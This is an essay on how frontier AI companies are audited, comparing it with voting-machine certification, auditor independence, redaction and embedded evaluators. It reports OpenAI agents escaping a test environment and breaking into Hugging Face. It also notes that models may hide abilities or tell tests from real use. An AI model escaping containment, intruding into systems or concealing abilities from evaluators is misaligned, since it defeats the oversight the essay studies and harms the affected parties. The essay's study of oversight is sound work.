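In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to be audited under a voluntary accord with the White House that also covers internal controls and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for setting the standards that those auditors might check.

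Voting certification had similar problems. The federal standard had no threat model, vendors chose and paid the testing laboratories, nobody regularly reviewed the laboratories' work, and nobody withdrew the approvals based on it.

### What would count as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal for AI. It defines an audit as outside experts verifying a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". For example, if a company claimed that its coding assistant never deletes files without permission, the auditor would verify that claim. The auditor would also evaluate whether the company protects users' files well enough, even if the company had claimed nothing about them.

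Under this definition, even an excellent test of a public chatbot is not an audit. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits.

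The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions. The costs are the proposers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, its written reasoning and token scores; filters that the auditor can switch off; the company's word on much of the rest | Differences between the company's documents and its practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
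| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, full safety documents, samples of training and testing logs, interviews with staff | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, the training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with the hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
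| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice, hardware tests for tampering | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor of the coding assistant would run the file tests and largely trust the company's account of how it built and released the product. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the public product uses the same setup, and ask the engineers how they decided to release it. An AAL-3 auditor would watch the company make release decisions, and an AAL-4 auditor would assume the company might be faking the records.

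Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

AALs are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3, which Charnock and colleagues proposed in the same month. The access levels describe only what a company gives an evaluator, and the two scales do not match exactly. An AAL-1 auditor sees token scores, for example, but an evaluator does not get token probabilities until AL2. Good access does not guarantee a good audit, since Ciber had the vendors' source code but no proper method for testing security.

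### Threat models

The four levels amount to a threat model in which the audited company is the possible attacker. An AAL-1 auditor mostly trusts what the company says, an AAL-2 auditor can catch carelessness, and an AAL-4 auditor expects the company to cheat whenever it can. This improves on the 2005 voting guidelines, which left unclear whether election workers counted as a threat.

The levels do not specify which outside attackers a product has to withstand. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk that audits should cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. An auditor cannot tell from this list how skilled or persistent an attacker might be. Brundage and colleagues also found that companies and evaluators do not usually publish substantial threat models.

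Companies have good reason to keep some details private, because a full account of how someone might use a model to build a biological weapon could help someone do it. They could still publish the outline. For the coding assistant, it might specify that the product must resist a skilled attacker who hides instructions in a document, but need not resist one who has already broken into the company's servers. Readers could then judge whether the auditor's tests were hard enough.

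The auditor also needs to know what result is good enough, but no generally accepted criteria define this in enough detail. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is one NIST released in 2023, and companies do not have to follow it.

### Why the audit covers the company

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. The company may have many models, including internal ones with fewer restrictions than the product the auditor tested. It may change the settings after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may help with it when someone splits the request across several chats, or when the model uses tools on a long task. A company may also protect its weights poorly even if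 its public API is secure. At least two frontier companies have lost AI research secrets to theft.

Auditors should therefore examine the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Suppose the company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a month, but its records account for only 70. If idle time explains only 10 of the missing 30, the auditor should ask what used the other 20, since it might be an undisclosed model. Auditors can also interview staff to learn whether the people responsible for safety can delay a release or can only object in writing.

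The voting reviews support this wider scope, since Trail of Bits's review of Voatz and MicroSolved's review in Ohio both found weaknesses outside the software. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they had escaped from a test environment.

The drawback of a company-wide audit is that the same few experts have more to examine. Reviewing documents and interviewing staff are also easier than running experiments, so an auditor short of time may end up checking paperwork instead. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing has had this problem. A company-wide audit should therefore supplement tests of the most dangerous models, and the report should state how much time the auditors spent on each.

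### What the law requires

Few laws yet require an outside audit. The table shows the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who must have an outside examination | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign it and make models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Independent evaluators |
| California SB 53 | Law | Nobody | – |
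| New York RAISE Act | Law | Nobody | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Frontier developers, every year | Independent auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers that want to release an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers of advanced models, before internal or public use | Government evaluators inside the company |

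The EU's code exempts a company from outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator without success. Companies are to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. They match these standards to their three access levels, with best practice at the lowest. On that reading, a company could satisfy the code with a black-box evaluation.

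SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far such evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Brundage and colleagues found that both laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

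Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315. The bill requires an annual independent audit and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition, which advised on its wording. AI companies mostly sell the same models everywhere, so an audit required by one state could benefit people in the others.

Congress has two versions of the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties (LegiScan's *US HB9925*, 2026), and the House referred it to committee the same day. It would apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later modifications (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The bill would give larger developers more duties and aims to replace differing state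 rules with national ones (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A senior OpenAI executive endorsed the plan to require outside reviews (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

Trahan, a Democrat, has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the closest access, because they would work inside the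 companies and test models before internal use. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the companies would probably release several new models in that time.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company usually negotiates a private contract with each evaluator, and the public rarely sees the terms. This arrangement has advantages. The company that creates the risk pays for the evaluation, has the money to do so, and can hire the right specialists quickly without waiting for a new law. Makers of consumer goods have long paid independent laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories because buyers wanted assurance.

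An auditor who upsets a client may lose the next contract. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts concealed huge frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Even an auditor who takes no money from the company depends on its goodwill for access.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors whom companies pay:

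- The fee must not depend on the result, and standard contracts should make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.
- The lead auditor must own no shares in the company. Other members of the team may own some but must disclose them.
- People who move between the company and the auditor must wait before working on its audits. If the wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone else's lead.
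- Audit firms must keep audits separate from consulting and must not depend on any one client for much of their income.

The last rule is hard to meet in such a small industry. People in other professions often worry when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Even a firm that audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees, and did no other work, would get about 17% from each, which is over both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit for AI or using auditors that also have other business.

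They do not think these safeguards are enough for the higher levels. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. They wanted progress on other ways to pay by the end of 2026. In December, the six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire their own auditors by the same date.

One alternative is for a regulator to collect fees from the companies and assign the auditors. In 2007, the EAC's chair asked Congress for this power over voting laboratories. The companies would still pay, but an auditor could report problems without losing the client. At the AAL-2 estimate of $1 million per audit, auditing each of the six companies once a year would cost about $6 million, which a modest fee could cover. But a regulator that knows less than the companies may assign the wrong experts or take months to assign anyone. It may also protect the industry it depends on for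 fees. A critic accused the EAC of being too deferential to voting-machine makers even though it did not collect the laboratories' fees.

Public institutes could do the audits themselves. They have no clients to lose, and they can use secret intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them. The best argument against relying on public institutes is that the state would set the rules, do the tests and decide whether a model may go on sale, and nobody outside government would be in a position to catch its mistakes. Governments also struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and a new government may change an institute's priorities. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors under public supervision, while the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want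 the government to do the testing.

Philanthropy can pay for work that neither companies nor governments want. The Princeton group did not need a vendor's permission to study Diebold's machine, and a donor could pay for equally unwelcome research on AI. But a donor cannot compel a company to open its records, and can stop paying at any time. Donors may also have views or investments of their own. Their money would be especially useful for repeating existing audits and publishing how well they hold up. Brundage and colleagues want donors, companies, investors and insurers to fund this work.

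For routine audits, the regulator's fee is the best of these arrangements because it makes companies pay without letting them choose their auditors. But it requires a regulator with enough expertise to choose well, which the United States has not yet created. Until it does, companies could at least let someone else, such as an association of evaluators, pick the auditor from a list.

### Who checks the auditors

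Some states have begun to build accreditation systems. The Transparency Coalition describes two California laws from 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia has directed a legislative commission to study licensing.

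A register of approved auditors makes it harder for a company to hire a sympathetic but unqualified reviewer and call the result an audit. But if regulators define an audit broadly, the register could also exclude researchers who work without the company's invitation. The researchers who first exposed the flaws in Diebold's software would not have been on any official list, and neither would the MIT group that studied Voatz. A safer rule would restrict who can sign an official audit but let anyone test products and publish criticism.

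Registration also reveals little about the quality of an auditor's work. Ciber had been testing voting software for about nine years before federal inspectors found that it lacked proper methods. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee company accountants after Enron collapsed. This non-profit body would accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke accreditation when necessary, and its standards would need government approval. To make inspection possible, auditors would record their methods and evidence in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. They would also write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing results, so that they could not adjust the test to fit them.

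The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would license competing verification organisations. Fathom, a supporter of the bill, praises it for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Revocation on those grounds requires a visible failure, which is too late for a bill meant to prevent catastrophes. Competition among verifiers could also cause the problem Shamos described in voting system testing, where every vendor prefers the most lenient laboratory. Regular inspections would catch poor work sooner, especially if inspectors sometimes planted a known fault in a model to see whether the auditors found it.

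Losing a licence should also affect the approvals an auditor has already given. When Ciber lost its role, the systems it had tested stayed in use because the EAC and NASED each left the matter to the other. A law on AI audits could avoid this by setting a deadline for another auditor to repeat the work and naming the official who decides whether the product stays on sale in the meantime. An auditor who withdraws a finding can't take the product off the market, a power Bowen had over California's voting machines. Brundage and colleagues note that there is also no agreement yet on how much a product can change before an audit's findings should lapse.

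### Whether it is too early to certify AI

Critics of early certification can point to the voting standards. In 2007, laboratories were still testing most new systems against the 2002 standard, although newer guidelines existed. Some vendors satisfied the "system test" rule with a program that only displayed a message. AI testing is less mature than voting software testing was then. Auditors cannot yet reliably tell whether a model is hiding an ability, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A certificate based on today's methods could reward companies for passing tests that experts no longer trust, and give them a reason to resist better tests.

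Accreditation could also make people less careful. Pennsylvania stopped certifying voting systems itself because it trusted the federal laboratories. In finance, the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues consider it a benefit that an audit can help a company show in court that it took reasonable care, but a weak audit could help a careless company do the same.

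But without a standard, each developer defines its own audit. Developers already strongly influence when outsiders test a model, what they test and what they publish, and some do not name the evaluators. One company could give an auditor a week with a chatbot, another could give months with the weights, and both could announce that they had met the White House deadline. Customers would have no common terms for comparing the two audits, so this too would give them false assurance. Waiting for the science to mature would leave this arrangement in place.

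The objection applies mainly to rules about test methods and pass marks. Rules on who may audit, who pays, what access auditors get and what they must disclose do not go out of date when researchers invent a better test. The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, requires enough technical access for the question under study, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and fees that do not depend on the result, but it lets evaluators choose their own methods. Fathom likewise praises the July version of the FRONTIER Act for not writing a single testing method into law.

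Auditors still need a pass mark even if they are free to choose their methods. According to Fathom, the July bill would hold companies to "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and two competent auditors could disagree about what is adequate, much as vendors disagreed about what a system test was. A regulator could publish its interpretation, with worked examples, and revise it every year. Until then, an audit report would be more useful than a certificate if it stated what access and time the auditor had, which tests they ran and what they did not examine. An AAL-1 auditor could honestly report that three weeks of tests found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but that would not be enough evidence to call the model safe.

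## What reviewers may publish, and who decides

In 2007, California published its reviewers' findings but withheld the details that would have helped an attacker most. The source code teams wrote public reports and put file names and line numbers in confidential annexes. The public report by Blaze and colleagues covers Sequoia's system component by component, describes who could exploit each weakness, and includes the team's full threat model. A county official could learn from it that a poll worker could change the votes on a cartridge, and then have the cartridges guarded more closely. The report doesn't give the location of the faulty code, which an attacker would still have to find among 800,000 lines.

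The California Secretary of State also posted a statement by Wagner, one of the project's two leaders, on protecting security-sensitive information. The same web page has the contract with the university, a security plan for each kind of team, the reviewers' qualifications and the transcript of the hearing where the vendors responded. The state had opened its draft criteria to public comment in March, two months before the Sequoia team started work. Outsiders could therefore judge how the state had set up the review, though they could not see everything the reviewers wrote. A drawback of the annexes was that Ohio's reviewers got some of them too late to use.

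The test laboratories' reports had no public part, so hardly anyone outside the approval process could notice that Ciber lacked proper security tests.

### Sequoia's warning to Princeton

A vendor can also keep findings from the public by stopping the examination. In New Jersey's presidential primary in February 2008, some Sequoia machines printed totals in which the number of voters recorded for each party did not match the votes for that party's candidates. Sequoia blamed poll workers. The clerk of Union County planned to send a machine to Edward Felten at Princeton, who had helped write the vote-stealing program for Diebold's touchscreen.

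In March a Sequoia executive emailed Felten and his colleague Andrew Appel, warning that this would break the county's licence agreement. The company had hired lawyers to stop "any non-compliant analysis", and said it would also act against anyone who published reports on how its software behaved. The county dropped the plan. Neither professor had signed the agreement, but the county had, and it owned the machines, so Sequoia could stop the analysis without winning a case against them.

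Appel got access a few months later through a lawsuit over New Jersey's paperless machines. The judge ordered the state to provide machines and source code, and Appel and five other experts studied them for a month. They showed that someone could replace the chip holding the vote-counting program in about seven minutes. The judge withheld their report until October and then let them describe almost everything they had learned. Sequoia could argue in court for keeping details secret, but the judge decided which ones the experts could publish.

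### Swiss Post opens its code

Switzerland let far more people review the code. In February 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal service, published the source code of a new internet voting system built by the Spanish company Scytl. Readers had to register and accept conditions that required them to report any flaw they found and wait 45 days after their last exchange with the owners before publishing it, unless the owners agreed to a shorter period. Copies soon appeared elsewhere online, where people could read the code without registering.

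Swiss Post also invited hackers to attack the system for four weeks, with cash rewards. More than 3,000 people registered, and none broke in. During the same weeks, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied the code and found that the proofs meant to show a correct count could be false.

The system encrypts each vote. Before decryption, several servers in turn shuffle the votes and encrypt them again, so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could swap votes during the shuffle, so each one must also produce a mathematical proof that the same votes came out as went in. The proof uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server fixes a number m at the start and can reveal it later, but should not be able to change it. In simplified form, a commitment is

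c = gᵐ × hʳ

where g and h are public numbers and r is random. This is safe only if nobody knows how g and h are related. Suppose a cheat knows that h = g². The commitment then equals g raised to the power m + 2r. If the cheat sealed m = 3 with r = 4, the power is 11. But m = 5 with r = 3 also gives 11, so the cheat can open the same envelope and show a 5.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague found that Swiss Post's code did not ensure that nobody knew such a relationship, called a trapdoor. A server that knew the trapdoor could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the same flaw independently. Lewis and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had planted it, and thought it looked like an ordinary mistake. They then found another flaw, in the proof that the servers had decrypted the votes correctly. A cheating server could turn valid votes into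 nonsense and still produce a proof that passed the check.

Swiss Post answered that an attacker would need control of its computers and help from several insiders. Sequoia had made a similar objection in 2007, but the objection was weaker in Swiss Post's case because its proofs existed to expose cheating by insiders.

Earlier examiners had not prevented any of this. Swiss Post said that someone had pointed out the shuffle mistake in 2017 but that Scytl had only partly corrected it. Four cantons were already using an older version of the system, which was certified under the federal rules. One of the newly found weaknesses also affected that version, and Swiss Post withdrew it from the May 2019 national vote.

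In June the Swiss government dropped its plan to make internet voting a regular way to vote. Under new rules in force since July 2022, the Federal Chancellery commissions most examinations itself instead of leaving them to the cantons and Swiss Post. The operator must publish the code and documents and keep paying rewards for reports of flaws. At most 30% of a canton's voters, and 10% of voters nationally, may use the system. The Chancellery hired examiners including Pereira and Teague, and published the results. Trials resumed in three cantons in June 2023.

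Publishing the code helped because a few people with rare expertise chose to read it. The 3,000 registered hackers could not replace them, and an official asked to pick three reviewers in advance might not have chosen these people. The 45-day delay would not have prevented anyone from publishing.

The comparison with AI is an inference, and it is imperfect because anyone who downloads a frontier model's weights has the model, whereas downloading Swiss Post's code does not let anyone vote twice. AI companies therefore have a better reason than Swiss Post to limit access to a few reviewers. They have less reason to stop those reviewers from publishing their findings.

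### Evaluators inside the companies

On 13 October 2026 Reuters reported on "a fight over what gets made public" behind the AI industry's calls for independent reviews. Two days later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have desks and computers at the company and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

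In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An assessor can refuse the delay, but may find that hard if it hopes to be invited back.

METR had worked under several sets of terms before these. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved what non-public information it could disclose. Under that arrangement, information stays secret unless the company agrees to release it. If the company instead has a right to redact, it must identify what it wants removed, and the evaluator can see how much that is.

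An evaluator who has seen the full text can also judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received the unredacted version. It assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their general scope and whether it agreed with the company's public reasons for them. This gave readers an outside opinion on redactions they could not check themselves.

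### What Anthropic removed

The first large test of such terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, a broader right than it had described in October. METR could state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information.

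METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

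A right to redact can therefore have much of the effect of a veto. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company that can redact any non-public information can remove most of the evidence for a report's conclusions. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had seen it.

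Even so, the public learned something it would not have learned from Anthropic alone. In its public risk report in August, the company had written that its research was "not yet" twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up just below a factor of two and the company thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

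Both descriptions of 1.97 are true, but the difference mattered because the company used a threshold to warn of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. It adds that those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor who could report only the company's public figures could not have raised that doubt.

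### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own findings the same day. METR's report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

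The investigators were limited to six days, seven questions and no queries to the main model, and they also had to accept OpenAI's control over what they published. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI agreed at the outset to let them describe the general scope and terms of the work, but could redact any other non-public information. The two sides negotiated the wording used to describe the redactions, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

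That opening statement takes little effort to provide and is very useful, because without it a reader could not tell whether the investigators or the company's lawyers had caused a gap in the argument. The laboratories that tested voting machines provided no similar statement.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that they used an estimated $400,000 of credit for OpenAI's models during the inquiry, and that they warned this could weaken their investigation. If a model makes the same mistakes as the models it is examining, or overlooks their misbehaviour, the investigators may miss those problems too. Using another company's models for part of the work would be a useful check, but OpenAI would have to let its records leave the company or bring the other models in-house.

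The report still contained findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company missed several chances to notice what its agents were doing, the earliest in late May. They found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the details of the incident.

No law required OpenAI to allow an outside investigation, so the investigators had little power to demand better terms. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 obliges developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly, and that the break-in did not qualify.

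METR has since described what a thorough inquiry would need. The Decoder lists the requirements:

- The investigators can run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations.
- They have complete transcripts, or the test environments needed to reconstruct what happened.
- They can interview staff.
- They can search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

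For an even deeper inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It also sees a use for narrower investigations that give the public basic facts quickly. Six days and seven questions were reasonable terms for a first report of that kind, but poor ones for the only outside investigation.

The Sarasota County review showed that an inquiry into a narrow question need not be weak, but its reviewers had all the code and could question the programmers. The OpenAI investigators also had narrow questions, but their access was limited.

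| Examination | What could stay secret | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| California's reviews, 2007 | File names, line numbers and other sensitive details | The state |
| New Jersey lawsuit, 2008 | A small part of the findings | A judge |
| Swiss Post's code, 2019 | New flaws, for 45 days | Swiss Post and Scytl, under terms fixed in advance |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | OpenAI |
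| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information, but not the fact that Anthropic had redacted some | Anthropic |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Information in categories set in advance | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Confidential information | OpenAI |

Someone other than the vendor made the final decision about what reviewers could publish in the two American voting reviews, but in all four AI arrangements the company being examined makes that decision.

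### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

The first reason is strong, because publishing a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon could do more harm than publishing a line number in Sequoia's code. California's solution still works in most cases. The auditor can publish the kind of weakness, how often the attack succeeded and how serious the result was, and put the prompt itself in a confidential annex. Once the company has repaired the weakness, the reason for withholding the prompt may disappear. Knowledge about weapons is an exception, because it stays dangerous after the repair.

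Theft is also a real concern, because attackers target auditors too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information. These incidents are a good reason for auditors to hold as little confidential material as they can, and to leave it on the company's computers where possible, but they don't justify keeping an auditor's conclusions secret.

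Privacy can justify removing people's names and conversations from a report, but it rarely justifies removing totals. For example, a company can reveal that an assistant deleted files without permission in 40 of a million sessions and still not identify any users.

Commercial secrecy is the hardest reason for redaction to judge. Anthropic argues that publishing its research methods could speed up other developers, which could make AI more dangerous if those developers are less careful. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider who cannot see the passages cannot tell which purpose they serve. Voting machine vendors invoked trade secrets too, yet the flaws that Blaze's team found in Sequoia's code included passwords with a few characters added to the end, which no competitor would have wanted to copy.

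These reasons have to be weighed against the harm that withholding evidence does to everyone who must rely on the result. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. The science of whether people might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods for measuring that risk. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. An auditor's signature can stand for well-known methods in a mature field, but in this one Cotra wants researchers to see the evidence so that they can argue about what it means. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity, a month after the Hugging Face report came out.

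The voting reviews support Cotra's argument. Ohio's teams were able to confirm and extend California's findings because California had published them. AI auditors have much less to build on when the previous audit was redacted.

A fairer rule would let the company propose redactions and let somebody else settle disputes, as the judge did in New Jersey. This could be a regulator, or an arbitrator chosen by both sides before the audit. The company would have to give a reason for each cut and a date when it expires, since a training method worth hiding now may be common knowledge in a year. Whoever decides would need to understand the subject and work quickly, because an audit is much less useful if it comes out after the next model is on sale. Until such a body exists, a company could at least send the full report to the government when it publishes the redacted one.

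### A few people inside, many outside

There are few embedded evaluators because a company has to find each one a desk, check their background and trust them with its secrets. Embedded evaluators may also come to see problems the way their hosts do. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can remove them, which a bank can't do with its examiners. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

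Close access does not make results comparable either. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Repeating another evaluator's test may also require the model's weights. If METR measures something at Anthropic and Apollo Research measures it differently at OpenAI, readers may be unable to tell which company's model is safer.

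Outside researchers see less, but there are many of them, and a company cannot redact their work. But they are vulnerable to legal action. A voting machine vendor could threaten a county with its licence agreement, and when a student analysed the Voatz app, the company reported the activity, which led to an FBI investigation. Voatz later told the US Supreme Court, in a case about the main federal computer crime law, that such research should require permission from the company being studied.

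Voting researchers eventually got some legal protection. US copyright law forbids breaking the digital locks on software, even if nothing is copied. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions, allowed good-faith security research on consumer devices and explicitly included voting machines. The exception took effect a year later, and in 2017 hackers at the DEF CON conference began taking voting machines apart in public.

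That exception does little for people who test AI models. They usually reach a model through an account on the company's servers, and the terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a similar exception for AI research. It reasoned that the obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, and that copyright law could not remove that control.

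Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed another remedy that year in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws, and not to close their accounts. Protecting accounts matters as much as legal protection, because a researcher without an account cannot test the model.

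A company can fairly object that a criminal could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted outside bodies, such as universities, could vouch for people and their accounts. The company could also decide afterwards whether someone followed the rules, for example by reporting a dangerous answer privately and not sharing it. But a company can withdraw its promise by changing its policy, and it would still judge who had acted in good faith. A law could protect researchers more reliably by giving that decision to a court and setting a maximum delay before publication, as Swiss Post did.

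The two groups could also help each other. An outsider who gets a coding assistant to delete files cannot find out how often this happens to customers, but an embedded evaluator may be able to look it up in the company's records. Trail of Bits similarly checked the MIT group's claims about Voatz, and because its report was public, people could learn that the company had been wrong to dismiss those claims.

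## Checking results without trusting the software

Even a reviewer with full access, plenty of time and the freedom to publish cannot show that a large program has no flaws. Many voting researchers concluded that an election should leave a record, separate from the software, that people can use to check who won. With a good record, officials can get the right result even if a machine has a bug that nobody has found.

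### Software independence

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of NIST defined software independence in a draft for the committee writing new federal guidelines (Rivest and Wack 2006). A voting system is software independent if an unnoticed fault in its programs cannot undetectably alter an election result. The software may still have flaws that change the count, but people must be able to detect the change without inspecting the software.

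In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) suggests imagining an attacker who can secretly replace every program in the system. If the attacker could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. Diebold's paperless touchscreens fail this test because the Princeton group's program changed the votes and the logs together. Scanned paper ballots pass because officials can count them by hand.

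A system is strongly software independent if officials can also correct the error without holding the election again. Paper ballots usually allow this. If officials could tell that someone had changed 500 votes but couldn't recover the original votes, the system would be only weakly software independent, and they might have to hold a new election.

Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Confirming that a machine runs the certified software does not verify the results, because that software may contain errors.

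### How a risk-limiting audit works

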